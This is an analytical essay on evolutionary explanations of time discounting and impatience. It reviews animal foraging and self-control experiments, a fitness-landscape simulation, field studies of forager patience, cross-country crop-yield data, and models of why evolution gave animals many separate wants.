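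Fawcett and colleagues think that animals rarely face anything like a self-control task in nature. They recommend working out which rules do well in realistic surroundings, then checking how animals with those rules would behave in the laboratory. Stevens and Stephens also judge that such choices are likely to be rare, but they give no count. Recording how often wild foragers must give up one food to get another would test the hypothesis more directly than another experiment in which animals choose between two lit keys.

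## Do the foraging explanations hold up across species and tasks?

The short-term rule came from experiments on blue jays, but we can check whether other animals also ignore the time after food and lose less food in patch tasks than in self-control tasks.

### How starlings value an unpredictable wait

Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, gave six wild-caught starlings a choice between two keys. One key, the gamble, brought five units of turkey crumbs after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The other brought the same amount after a fixed delay, which a computer adjusted after every two test choices. The delay grew by a second if the bird had chosen the fixed delay both times and shrank by a second if it had chosen the gamble both times. The delay eventually hovers around a value that the bird treats as equal to the gamble. A 40-second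 pause followed every meal.

Where the delay settles depends on how the bird combines food and time. If it divides total food by total time, only the average wait matters, and the delay should settle at 31.5 seconds. But the bird might work out the food per second for each wait and then average the results. Five units after 2.5 seconds is 2 units a second, and five units after 60.5 seconds is 0.083. The average is 1.04, the same as five units after 4.8 seconds, so the delay should settle there.

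| How the bird combines food and time | Time it counts | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Total food divided by total time | Any of the below | 31.5 s |
| Average of the separate rates | Whole trial, pause included | 20.65 s |
| Average of the separate rates | Wait and eating | 8.46 s |
| Average of the separate rates | Wait only | 4.80 s |

The birds settled at 5.61 seconds on average, and the results differed significantly from every prediction except the last. This supports the claim that animals ignore the pause after food. It is also evidence against the idea that they fear losing delayed food, since these birds had completed thousands of trials that always ended in food.

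The averaging is harder to explain as good foraging. In an earlier experiment, starlings strongly preferred the same gamble to five units after a fixed 20-second delay. With a 40-second pause and 5 seconds of eating, that preference would reduce their food intake by 15 percent.

Averaging separate rates would also lead to mistakes in a patch. In the earlier example, a bird can stay 30 seconds for 2 more pellets or leave and get 2 pellets after 65 seconds. If the 65 seconds is an average of 10 and 120 seconds, a bird that averages the separate rates will value leaving at 0.108 pellets a second instead of 0.031. It will wrongly leave, because staying is worth only 0.067 pellets a second. The short-term rule therefore matches the long-term rate only where travel times don't vary much, or where birds average them in some other way.

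### Time after the reward

Experimenters add a longer pause after the sooner reward so that every trial lasts equally long. This works only if the animal notices the pause.

Suppose a monkey can choose between 135 microlitres of liquid after 1 second and 212 microlitres after 5 seconds. Each trial lasts 6 seconds and is followed by a 1-second gap, so the monkey waits 6 seconds for its next choice after the smaller reward and 2 seconds after the larger one. Both cycles last 7 seconds, so choosing the larger reward yields 57 percent more liquid in the same time.

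If the monkey assumes that 2 seconds follow either reward, the smaller one seems to yield 45 microlitres a second (135/3) and the larger one 30 (212/7), so it takes the smaller one. It would do the same if it knew that the time after a reward averages 4 seconds but hadn't noticed that the time depends on which reward it chose.

This monkey has no preference for early rewards. It wants as much liquid as possible and has got a time wrong. But if it allows c seconds after any reward, it values an amount A after a delay D at

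A/(D + c) = (1/c) × A/(1 + D/c)

The factor 1/c is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/c. An experimenter would therefore record a hyperbolic discount curve and preference reversals in an animal that doesn't discount at all. The less time the animal allows after the reward, the steeper the curve looks.

Blanchard and colleagues tested whether monkeys underestimate the pause after a reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes their two tasks, a standard one with 6-second trials and another in which the same pause, between 0 and 10 seconds long, followed whichever reward the monkey chose. Assuming that the monkeys were maximizing their long-term rate of reward, the researchers calculated the pause length that would explain their choices. In both tasks, it was shorter than the actual pause.

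But that calculation assumes that the monkeys don't discount later rewards. A monkey that timed the pause perfectly but valued later rewards less would also seem to underestimate it. Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) provide better evidence in *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys*. They found that monkeys looked less impatient when given explicit information about the task.

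Poor timing probably does not fully explain the neglect, because animals judge intervals from milliseconds to minutes too accurately, as *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that animals time a period less precisely when they have little control over what happens in it, as in the pause after a reward. The neglect would then save effort and might do little harm outside the laboratory.

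Benjamin Hayden, who co-wrote both monkey studies, concludes in his critical review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016), that there is very little evidence that animals in these tasks are impulsive. They may discount weakly or not at all, and the tasks may greatly overestimate their discounting. He adds that human and animal discount curves may have the same shape by coincidence, which the algebra above makes plausible.

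Monkeys also show preferences that no ordinary discount curve can explain. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, they preferred sequences of increasing rewards, which would require them to value later rewards more. A hyperbola does not always describe monkeys' choices best, either. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, an exponential curve fitted the choices of three macaques slightly better in 85 percent of cases. If the exponential curve is right, these macaques were impatient, but their preferences were consistent over time.

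### Monkeys and pigeons in patches

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a patch task and a self-control task in the same sessions. In the patch task, a monkey that stayed in a patch got liquid after 0.6 seconds. The amount started at 333 microlitres and shrank each time the monkey stayed. If it left, it waited between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds, depending on the session, without any liquid before reaching a fresh patch.

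In the self-control task, the monkeys' k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward seemed to lose half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. By the formula above, monkeys that didn't discount could make the same choices if they underestimated the time after each reward, treating it as 1.3 to 2.6 seconds when it averaged about 4.

Animals that discounted so steeply should have stayed in a patch long after it stopped being worthwhile. All four monkeys left much earlier, close to the time that would have earned them the most liquid. With outliers removed, three stayed slightly too long. The days when a monkey seemed most impatient in one task also did not match the days when it overstayed in the other.

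This is better evidence of patience than the blue jays' first patch task could provide. The jays had to stay to get the larger amount, so a habit of staying would have looked like patience. In a patch where food is running out, staying brings the sooner reward, so the same habit would look like impatience.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that six pigeons tended to stay in a patch even when leaving would have brought in more food. The birds preferred the smaller, sooner food in a self-control task, but they usually stayed in a patch when staying led to a larger total, which looked like the patience that the foraging explanation predicts. When the experimenters put the larger helping first, as Stephens and McLinn had done with jays, the pigeons also stayed for the smaller one, even when it took 60 seconds. Always staying in that condition would bring in about a fifth less food than always leaving.

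The habit persisted when the birds had to switch keys to stay. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that the pigeons were responding to the lights. Pecking to stay led to a light that signalled food, while pecking to leave led to a light that food never followed directly. The pigeons' patience in the ordinary patch task is therefore weak evidence of how they weigh food against time.

### Rats that erred in both tasks

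*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that animals are especially good at deciding when to leave a patch. Rats pressed a lever for sucrose water, getting less each time, or poked their noses into a hole to leave for a fresh patch. Eight rats did four patch experiments, and another eight did a fifth, followed by a self-control task.

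Kane and colleagues compared the rats with the marginal value theorem, the standard result that a forager does best to leave when the next harvest would bring in less per second than its overall average. The rats stayed too long in every experiment, but the way they responded to changes is more informative:

| Change to the patch task | Best response | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time rose from 10 to 30 s | Stay longer | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
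| Rewards shrank twice as fast | Leave earlier | Left 2.6 harvests earlier |
| All rewards and times doubled | No change | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| 3 s of the wait moved from after the reward to before it | No change | Left 2.3 harvests earlier |
| Delay after the reward rose from 3 to 12 s | Leave earlier | Left 1.4 harvests earlier |

The rats left earlier when 3 seconds of waiting came before the reward instead of after it. A simple reluctance to leave can't explain that. Their behavior looks like a preference for immediate reward. They would also have left earlier if they ignored the time after a reward, but the last row shows that they adjusted about as much as they should have when that time rose to 12 seconds.

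The self-control task offered rats 40 microlitres after 1 second or up to 120 microlitres after as long as 6 seconds. In one version, all trials lasted equally long, so waiting longer for the larger reward did not reduce the rats' total intake. They still chose the larger reward less often as the wait grew. The wait deterred them more in the other version, where it did reduce their intake, so here too they were taking into account time after the next reward.

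The model that best fitted both tasks gives a reward of amount A after a delay D the value

V = A × [w × e^(−aD) + (1 − w) × e^(−bD)]

where a is a fast discount rate, b a slow one, and w the weight on the fast one. Kane and colleagues call this quasi-hyperbolic. If a is very large, the first term disappears at any delay above zero and the beta-delta formula remains, with β equal to 1 − w. The overall discount rate falls with delay, so the model produces preference reversals.

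They then fitted the model to each rat's choices in one task and used it to predict choices in both. For three of the eight rats, the version fitted to foraging choices predicted self-control choices better than the version fitted to self-control choices did. The version fitted to self-control choices predicted less overstaying than the rats showed, so these rats were, if anything, more short-sighted in patches than in the self-control task. Blanchard and Hayden found the opposite in monkeys.

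This favours a general preference for early rewards over a rule that works only in patches. But one kind of error may lose the rats more food than the other. If a patch starts at 90 microlitres and loses 8 with each harvest, and each harvest and each journey takes 10 seconds, the best plan is to leave after four harvests. A rat that stays for eight, roughly what these rats did, gets only about 12 percent less sucrose in the same time. A rat that takes 40 microlitres instead of 120 in trials of equal length gets two-thirds less. Selection would do little to correct the rats' error in patches, and the study doesn't show in which task they lost more.

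Results in rats are also divided. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Evan Carter and David Redish in which rats tolerated longer delays for the larger reward in a patch task than in a self-control task. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the common pattern because they tested only simpler discount curves and usually counted only the next reward. In Kane and colleagues' own data, however, counting all future rewards did not improve predictions of foraging from the self-control choices.

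The rat results also don't rule out the timing argument for short-sighted rules. Kane and colleagues note that an animal whose estimates of future rewards get noisier with delay can behave as if it discounted hyperbolically.

### People who wait too long

*Reassessing intertemporal choice* adapted the blue jay experiment for students, with 216 in one experiment and 163 in another. Each student made ten choices between 25 cents sooner and 50 cents later in a patch task, and ten more in a self-control task. In the second experiment, when choosing the larger amount earned 14.5 cents a minute more, the fitted chance of choosing it was 83 percent in the self-control task and 91 percent in the patch task. The first experiment gave similar results, but a programming error gave half of its self-control groups the wrong pause.

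The patch task helped less when waiting was the worse choice. In one condition of the second experiment, taking the smaller amount earned 9.6 cents a minute more, yet most people in the patch task were too patient and usually waited for the larger one. They may have guessed that the session would end after a set number of choices, in which case waiting for the 50 cents every time would earn the most.

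People also take account of time after a reward. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes an earlier experiment in which one group chose between 4 points at once and 10 points after 15 seconds. Nearly everyone took the 4 points, which was the faster way to earn. When the experimenters added a 15-second pause after the 4 points, everyone chose the 10 points on the vast majority of trials. *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments* describes another experiment, in which people had a fixed total time to earn rewards and their choices came close to the best possible.

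A 2018 study by the psychologist Maayke Seinstra and colleagues found no difference between people's choices in the two kinds of task. In later descriptions of the study, Kane and colleagues report that a model of long-term rate explained both tasks, while Gomes-Ng and colleagues report that the short-term rule did.

People may do slightly better on patch-foraging tasks, but these experiments don't explain human present bias because they produced hardly any of it. A test with food or drink instead of money would be closer to what the animals faced.

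### Does an animal's way of life predict its patience?

If foraging shaped patience, animals that have to wait for their food should wait longer for a larger reward than animals that hunt prey that can escape. In 2005 Jeffrey Stevens, Elizabeth Hallinan and Marc Hauser compared two small South American monkeys, common marmosets and cotton-top tamarins. Marmosets feed heavily on gum, which they get by gnawing a tree and waiting for it to flow, while tamarins eat more insects. In a self-control task, the marmosets waited longer for the larger reward.

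In a companion study that replaced the delay with distance, the tamarins went farther for the larger reward. This was also attributed to foraging, since tamarins range over larger areas. Both explanations are reasonable, but two species provide only one comparison, and a foraging explanation is hard to refute if it can be based on either how a species waits for food or how far it travels. A proper test would rank many species by diet before measuring their patience.

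Diet is only one proposed explanation for the differences between species. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, note that researchers have attributed these differences to metabolic rate and brain size as well as ecology. Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green (2016), in *Delay Discounting*, conclude that much the same kind of curve describes discounting across species. Ecology might explain why the curve is steeper in some animals than in others, but it is less helpful for explaining why species with such different diets share its general shape.

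Even the steepness of discounting may not measure patience. *Time discounting and time preference in animals* suggests that the tasks overestimate discounting because animals overlook the time after a reward. If so, one species may look more patient than another merely because it learns the task better.

Scrub-jays should be a good test of the ecological view because they hide food and return for it later. Thom and Clayton let eight of them hide worms in three trays, then returned one tray after 1 hour, another after 25 hours and the third after 49 hours. Over the final three trials, the birds hid about as many worms in the tray returned first as in the one returned last. In another experiment, with a single tray, they hid an average of 5.2 worms when it was returned after 7 minutes and 5.0 when it was returned after 26 hours.

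Thom and Clayton consider the results inconclusive. The birds may not have cared how long they waited, or they may never have learned when each tray would return. It also isn't clear whether the birds' way of life should make them impatient or patient. Thom and Clayton had expected a preference for early recovery, because thieves raid the hidden food and dead insects rot. But hoarding also provides for the future, so ecology could have explained patience just as easily.

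## Did impatience become a mistake when people could store and save?

For most of human history, people could keep very little, unlike scrub-jays, which can hide food and come back for it. Meat rotted, other people took what was left over, and nothing earned interest. According to the mismatch hypothesis, people are impatient because impatience suited those conditions, and it became a mistake once granaries, money and contracts made waiting worthwhile.

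Every by-product explanation involves a mismatch in a loose sense. The bird in Dasgupta and Maskin's model chooses badly when it faces an atypical problem, and a short-term foraging rule fails in one-off choices. Those mistakes may be rare outside the laboratory, whereas if the mismatch hypothesis is right, people make the mistakes it describes routinely, for example every payday.

### Four claims in a chain

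The hypothesis is easier to test as four separate claims:

1. For most of human evolution, waiting for a larger reward usually paid badly.
2. Natural selection fitted inherited preferences to those payoffs.
3. Storage, money and contracts then made waiting pay.
4. Selection has not had time to catch up.

The third claim is hard to dispute. If meat loses a tenth of its value every day, only 4 percent is left after a month. Grain that loses a tenth of its value in a year still has 99 percent of it after a month.

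The second claim is weaker than it looks. Spoilage explains why people would eat today's meat today, but not why they would prefer a small kill today to a large one next week, since the later kill would also be fresh. And because selection could hardly shape attitudes to saving while nobody could save, the preferences people had when they first stored grain may have been untested by selection rather than adapted to earlier conditions.

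The fourth claim depends on how many more surviving children patient people had. At 29 years per generation, 6,000 years is about 200 generations. Suppose that one family in 100 is patient at the start, that patient families have 5 percent more surviving children than others, and that every child inherits the trait. After 200 generations, 99 percent of families would be patient, but only 7 percent would be if the advantage were 1 percent. Children resemble their parents less closely than this, which slows selection, but a few thousand years is not obviously too short for patience to spread.

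Even if all four claims are true, they explain impatience but not preference reversals. A constant discount rate that is too high for modern life would be just as much a leftover from the past as a rate that falls with delay. To explain reversals, the mismatch hypothesis needs a mechanism from one of the other theories.

### A population crossing a valley

Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated how selection might act when rewards are distant. They started from the biologist Sewall Wright's fitness landscape, a map of possible traits on which height represents success in surviving and reproducing. A population on a low peak has trouble reaching a higher one, because the traits in between are less successful than those on either peak.

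Villmoare and colleagues treated distance across this landscape as time. In each run, 500 agents started on a peak that had just disappeared, with a near peak and a far peak ahead of them. The agents themselves didn't move, but those closer to a peak were more likely to survive and reproduce, and their offspring landed close to them. The population therefore shifted over the generations, though it could not go backwards. The researchers placed the far peak at various distances, made it up to 20 times as high as the near one, and gave the population 5,000 generations to reach it.

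When the far peak was twice as far away, it had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high before the population consistently passed over the near one. At three or four times the distance, it had to be up to 20 times as high. In a press release from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), Villmoare said that a reward 50 or even 100 percent better "wasn't enough". His claim is a little stronger than the paper's results, since some populations crossed when the far peak was 1.5 times as high.

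The researchers then made the far peak unreliable by sometimes lowering it in one version and sometimes removing it in another. The table gives the average distance populations could reach, as a multiple of the distance to the near peak.

| Uncertainty factor | Far peak sometimes lower | Far peak sometimes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
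| 0.99 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The simulation became cumbersome to run at distances beyond 4, so the first row may reflect a limit of the program rather than of selection. Villmoare and colleagues conclude that any uncertainty makes the distant reward extremely unlikely to win. The right-hand column partly supports this, but in the other version an uncertainty factor of 0.5 made hardly any difference.

### Nobody in the simulation waits

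The larger problem is that no agent in the simulation chooses between two dates, waits for anything or discounts anything. An agent born on the far peak enjoys its advantages immediately, and one born between the peaks is badly off all its life. Only the evolution of the population takes time, over many generations.

The idea of a fitness valley applies to patience only if slightly patient animals do worse than both impatient and very patient ones. This is sometimes true, because an animal that waits for most of the necessary time and then gives up loses the small reward without gaining the large one. But if fruit ripens steadily, each extra day of waiting brings a little more food, so selection can increase patience in small steps.

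The multiples are also hard to interpret. Apart from a fixed minimum, an agent's chance of reproducing in the simulation rises with

height/(1 + height)

If the near peak has a height of 1, this value is 0.5 there and 0.95 on a peak 20 times as high. The chance of surviving rises in the same proportion. So a reward that the press release describes as 20 times as large less than doubles an agent's chance of reproducing at each step.

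The width of the peaks matters too. The far peak's effect at the near peak is only a fraction of its height, equal to e^(−(d/s)²), where d is the gap between the peaks and s is the width of the far one. If the gap is twice the width, the fraction is 2 percent. If the gap equals the width, it is 37 percent, and a much lower far peak could attract the population. Distance in the simulation has no unit, so "twice as far" could mean two minutes instead of one or 20 years instead of ten, and we can't compare the results with a discount rate measured in pigeons or people.

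Villmoare and colleagues present temporal discounting mainly as a limit on what natural selection could produce, but add that in humans it is also mismatched to modern conditions. They argue that for about 98 percent of our species' roughly 300,000 years, nomadic foragers could hardly predict their circumstances more than a few weeks ahead. Villmoare told UNLV that people could make reliable investments in most areas of life only with the complex agricultural societies of the last 5,000 to 7,000 years. None of this comes from the simulation, which includes no farming and keeps payoffs fixed after the start. The historical claim is also doubtful, because foragers who can't forecast next month's weather may still know when the dry season begins and when each fruit ripens.

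They allow some exceptions. Selection can favor storing food if the store is reliably there when the animal returns, as with scrub-jays and some spiders. It can also favor long delays in bodily development, such as the 17 years some cicadas spend as nymphs, because that process is more predictable than the outside world.

For people, Villmoare expects the better long-term option to win more often when switching to it brings smaller and more predictable losses. He gives the example of US health insurance before the Affordable Care Act, when someone who left a job to start a business might lose the whole family's cover, so staying was safer. But someone who stays for that reason is responding to a loss they would face now, as the main rival to the mismatch hypothesis predicts.

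### One stock cube or five

A better test compares people who store little with people who store and save. *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions* (Salali and Migliano, 2015) reports such a comparison among the Mbendjele BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Republic of Congo. The researchers offered 186 adults either one stock cube today or five tomorrow. The BaYaka value these cubes for flavouring food.

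Some of the BaYaka lived in two forest camps, where they mainly hunted and gathered. Others lived in a logging town, where they more often worked for wages and bought most of their food. The third group were Bantu farmers in a village. The regression coefficients imply these shares:

| Group | Number of adults | Took one cube today |
|---|---|---|
| BaYaka in forest camps | 53 | 81% |
| BaYaka in the logging town | 111 | 45% |
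| Bantu farmers | 22 | 41% |

Salali and Migliano write that the BaYaka in the forest discounted the future five times as much as those in town, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the forest, about 4.3 people took one cube right away for each person who waited, compared with 0.8 in town. The share of people who took one cube was less than twice as high in the forest as in town.

Some BaYaka moved from the forest to a logging town too recently for selection to explain the difference between the two groups. Salali and Migliano favor the view that people adjust their patience to their circumstances. In the forest camps, people share on demand and social norms prevent anyone from accumulating much, so waiting for more may not be worthwhile. For example, someone who expects to give away four of tomorrow's five cubes gains nothing by waiting.

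But that would make the choice a poor measure of patience. If a person values cubes in proportion to their number and expects to keep all five, taking one today over five tomorrow implies a daily discount of at least 80 percent. Four-fifths of forest adults are unlikely to apply such a rate to everything they want. Some may have expected to share, and others may have doubted that the researchers would come back with the cubes.

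Another possible explanation is that patient people are more likely to move to town. Within the BaYaka sample, people who often worked for wages were more patient, but the work may have made them patient, or patient people may have been more likely to take it up. The amount men had paid as bride price, which they have to accumulate in advance, didn't predict their choices. Salali and Migliano also found no effect of age, although Rogers's theory predicts that young adults will be the most impatient.

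They cite two other comparisons that point the same way. The Mikea of Madagascar, who forage and farm, chose immediate, low-risk options more often than neighbouring farmers and fishers. The Tsimane of Bolivia were more impatient on average than people in Western samples. Neither group lives by foraging alone, though. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, the Tsimane hunt, fish and gather, but also grow plantains, rice, manioc and corn.

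Repeated tests of 154 Tsimane also showed large differences within one society. People with more schooling were more patient, and a person's discount rate in one quarter was only weakly related to their rate in another. School may teach patience, or patient people may stay in school longer. Either way, patience depends on something in a person's life as well as on a preference shared by the whole species.

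### Did better harvests make people more patient?

If selection or culture has changed how patient people are since they began to farm, patience should have increased most where farming rewarded waiting most. In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, Galor and Özak (2016) modeled how this could happen and tested the model across countries.

Adults in the model work for two periods. They can hunt, gather or farm for subsistence and get R₀ in each, or plant crops, live on 1 unit in the first period and harvest R₁ in the second. They plant only if the weight they give to the second period is greater than

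ln R₀/(ln R₁ − ln R₀)

With R₀ = 2 and R₁ = 8, that threshold is 0.5. If a better crop raises R₁ to 16, the threshold falls to 0.33, and less patient people start planting too. Planters have more to spend on children in the second period, so they have more children. They also learn from good harvests that waiting is worthwhile, and pass this on. Patience therefore spreads, and ends up higher where crops yield more.

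To test this, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories a hectare could produce in each place with simple, rain-fed farming. They based these estimates on climate rather than actual harvests, because patient people might farm better. For 87 countries, they compared the estimated yields with an index of long-term orientation, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much a culture values thrift, perseverance and future rewards.

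A one-standard-deviation increase in potential yield went with a score 9.1 points higher, after adjustment for continent, geography and the date when farming began. The difference rose to 13.3 points when yields were measured where each population's ancestors had lived. When both measures were included together, only ancestral yield still predicted the score.

After 1500, ships carried crops such as maize and potatoes between the continents, raising potential yields more in some places than in others. Galor and Özak used this as a natural experiment. Scores were 10.6 points higher for each standard deviation of potential yield before 1500, and 9.9 points higher for each standard deviation of the later gain. They argue that the effect of the later gain is unlikely to be explained by patient people migrating to fertile land, because the link would then be stronger in samples with more migration,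 and it was weaker.

They also studied people in Europe whose parents came from other countries. Those whose parents came from high-yield countries were more likely to say they planned for the future instead of taking each day as it came.

These findings are a problem for both sides. If patience rose in response to crops that arrived after 1500, it changed within 18 to 25 generations, which Galor and Özak consider perhaps too short for genetic change but long enough for cultural change. That would make it much less likely that the preference has stayed fixed since the Stone Age. But the attitude to planning that migrants' children in modern Europe inherit looks like a cultural leftover from farms their families may have left long ago, not a response to present conditions.

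Another result counts against the idea that genetic change has been slowly correcting the mismatch. If selection had been raising patience ever since people could store grain, the populations that took up farming first should now be the most patient. In Galor and Özak's data, however, an additional 2,350 years of farming was associated with a patience score about 6.5 points lower, or 4.3 points lower after adjusting for ancestry. Galor and Özak suggest that early states may have reduced the reward for investing in harvests by taxing them.

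The index used in these comparisons began with interviews of IBM employees and doesn't involve choices between rewards at different times, so it can't distinguish impatience from present bias. Neighbouring countries also resemble one another in climate, religion, history and much else, so 87 countries provide far fewer than 87 independent tests. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for such spatial patterns to 25 studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. The slides for *Understanding Persistence* (2020) list Galor and Özak's work among the studies checked.

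Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, propose another test: replacing the supposed historical cause with artificial noise that varies smoothly across the map. If the noise predicts the outcome about as well as crop yields do, the original correlation means little. Galor and Özak report that their results hold after correcting for spatial correlation and that unmeasured factors are unlikely to explain them. This is some reassurance, but a geographic correlation is still weak evidence about how selection affected people's preferences.

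### Foragers who planned ahead

An older objection is that foragers did invest in the future, though not by storing food. They spent years learning to hunt, made tools before they needed them, and in effect lent each child a very large amount of food. They also gave meat to people who might feed them later. This complicates the first claim in the chain, because sharing meat was a way to save for later even when foragers couldn't preserve it.

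A defender of the mismatch hypothesis can reply that none of this requires general patience. Parents feed a child because they love it, and a boy practises with a bow because it's fun and earns him respect. Selection could have made each valuable investment immediately rewarding and left people impatient about everything else. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis. People would then struggle to save for a pension because nothing about it is enjoyable now, whatever their general discount rate.

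We also cannot observe the conditions to which our ancestors supposedly adapted. Salali and Migliano assume that present-day foragers make decisions like those of prehistoric ones. But the forest camps they studied were near roads built by a logging company, and people there sold game to traders and spent the money on alcohol, cigarettes and clothes. Some foraging societies also store food and accumulate wealth. If ancestral groups varied as much, selection may have favored people who could adjust their patience to local conditions over people whose patience was fixed.

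### Impatience as a response to hardship

On this rival view, impatient people aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a family needs 10 units of food to get through the night and has 8. It should take 2 more units now rather than 20 next week. A family with a full store should wait for the 20. A single evolved rule, "hurry when waiting is harmful or risky", would produce both choices.

Villmoare and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mell, Baumard and André, who argue that selection favors steeper discounting in deprived environments because people lose more by waiting there. *Evolutionary biology explains why we make bad long-term decisions* (Advanced Science News, 2024) describes some evidence from children. In the 1970s, psychologists offered children one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited 15 minutes, and those who waited did better later in school and work. When researchers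 repeated the study with many more children, a child's ability to wait was a better indicator of the family's social and economic background than of the child's prospects.

Hardship gives people a reason to be impatient, but it doesn't easily explain why a family that expects to be just as poor next month would make a patient plan and then abandon it. It also doesn't easily explain why comfortable people save too little by their own standards. They may be responding to something else in the present, such as advertising or easy credit, but if researchers can always point to some present cause, their theory is no more testable than one that can always appeal to conditions in the Stone Age.

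### A way to tell them apart

Salali and Migliano suggest following individuals as they move from forest camps to towns. This would show whether people become more patient after the move or were already more patient before it. An experiment could go further by giving randomly chosen households in a foraging community a secure way to store food or money, and testing everyone's patience before and for several years afterwards.

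If impatience is a response to present conditions, the households with storage should become more patient once they have learned that it works. If it is a trait inherited from a time before storage, they should stay about as impatient as their neighbours without storage, even after years in which waiting has always left them better off. If parents barely change but children who grow up with storage are more patient, people probably set their level of patience early in life.

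The choices would have to involve something people consume on the spot, such as a hot meal, because storage makes five stock cubes more useful even if people's patience doesn't change. The experimenters should also include some choices in which both rewards are at least a month away, and repeat them when the earlier reward is due. Nobody did this with the BaYaka, so we don't know whether those who took one cube today would have planned to wait for five. If people in households with secure stores still switched to the earlier reward when it was due, that would be better evidence of an evolutionary leftover than impatience alone.

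They still wouldn't prove that impatience had once been useful, because it would persist in the same way if it came from a limit on what natural selection could produce. To show that it was once useful, researchers would need to compare patient and impatient families in places where people still can't store or save. If the mismatch hypothesis is right, the impatient families should raise at least as many surviving children as the patient ones.

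## Why did evolution install many wants instead of one?

All the explanations so far assume an animal that wants food and address only how long it will wait. Animals want food, sex, warmth and status for their own sake, and people even give up children for other goods. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives the example of the demographic transition, when incomes rose but people had fewer children. Yet natural selection favors only what leaves more descendants, so the best design might seem to be an animal that wanted descendants and treated food merely as a means of having them.

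The reason for this bears on inner conflict, because an animal with only one want would have nothing to set against it.

### What ancestors can pass on

Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm who hires a manager. The manager knows the daily business better than the owner, so the owner leaves the decisions to him but pays him in a way that makes him care about profit. The comparison is shorthand for which animals end up with the most descendants, since selection doesn't intend anything.

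Inherited wants can reflect effects that only show over many generations, such as how a varied diet benefits descendants. An individual won't live long enough to learn these effects, but she can learn where to hunt this week, which inherited wants can't reflect.

In Robson and Robalino's model, a forager chooses which foods to look for and where. If her chances of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have made the whole routine innate. When the chances change too fast for that, she does best if she inherits wants that reflect how each mixture of foods affects her reproduction, and works out for herself where to go and how to divide her time. If the fish move to another river, she can follow them without any change in her genes.

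An individual who wanted only to have children would have too few of them to learn from experience which choices produce more. Suppose option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. A yields 5/3 offspring on average and B yields 4/3. Suppose also that an individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and picks at random if they tied.

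| Result of the two trials | Probability | Commits to |
|---|---|---|
| A gives more | 4/9 | A |
| A and B give the same | 4/9 | A or B, equally often |
| B gives more | 1/9 | B |

She commits to B with probability 1/9 + 2/9, or a third of the time, while someone born preferring A never does. Not counting the trials, experimenters average 1.56 offspring and those born preferring A average 1.67, so those born preferring A double in number relative to experimenters in about ten generations. More trials help surprisingly little. After five trials of each option, or ten births, the experimenter would still choose wrongly about 14 percent of the time.

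The advantage lasts only while A remains the better option. If A and B changed places so often that A was better in fewer than two-thirds of lifetimes, the experimenter would choose correctly more often than someone born preferring A. We should therefore expect people to be born wanting things that have stayed useful for a very long time, and to learn about the rest.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares wants to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it gave points for pieces and positions that tend to lead to a win. A scale like this also needs fewer entries than a list of rules. An animal choosing between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules, one for each pair, but only 100 values.

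### How strong should a want be?

Rayo and Robson calculate how inherited and local information should combine. Suppose the best amount of some food is σ, which nobody knows, and that eating an amount x lowers reproduction by (x − σ)². Ancestral experience points to an amount s, and the individual's own observations point to t. If λ is the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the total, the best choice is

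x = λs + (1 − λ)t

The individual doesn't know s, but she will still make this choice if she maximizes the expected value of

−(x − σ)² − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

The first term is reproduction, and the second is an inborn dislike of eating more or less than s. This dislike substitutes for information from ancestral experience that she never had. If that experience points to 10 units and her own observations point to 6, she should eat 8 when the two are equally reliable and 9.6 when λ, the weight on ancestral experience, is 0.9.

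The theory therefore predicts strong wants and fears where ancestral experience was a much better guide than anything an individual could observe. Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, but they often have good reasons to cross a river and are better placed to judge those reasons themselves.

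The philosopher Jack Vromen doubts that such models describe anything that happened. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson showed that an animal with the right wants can follow a simple rule and arrive at the best long-run choice between two gambles with unknown odds. Vromen objects, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, that the animal must keep a running total of how much better one gamble has done than the other. A forgetful animal with the same wants that switched after every disappointing result might go on switching forever. He also finds no evidence that our ancestors faced such gambles, or that they competed with automata whose every choice was inherited.

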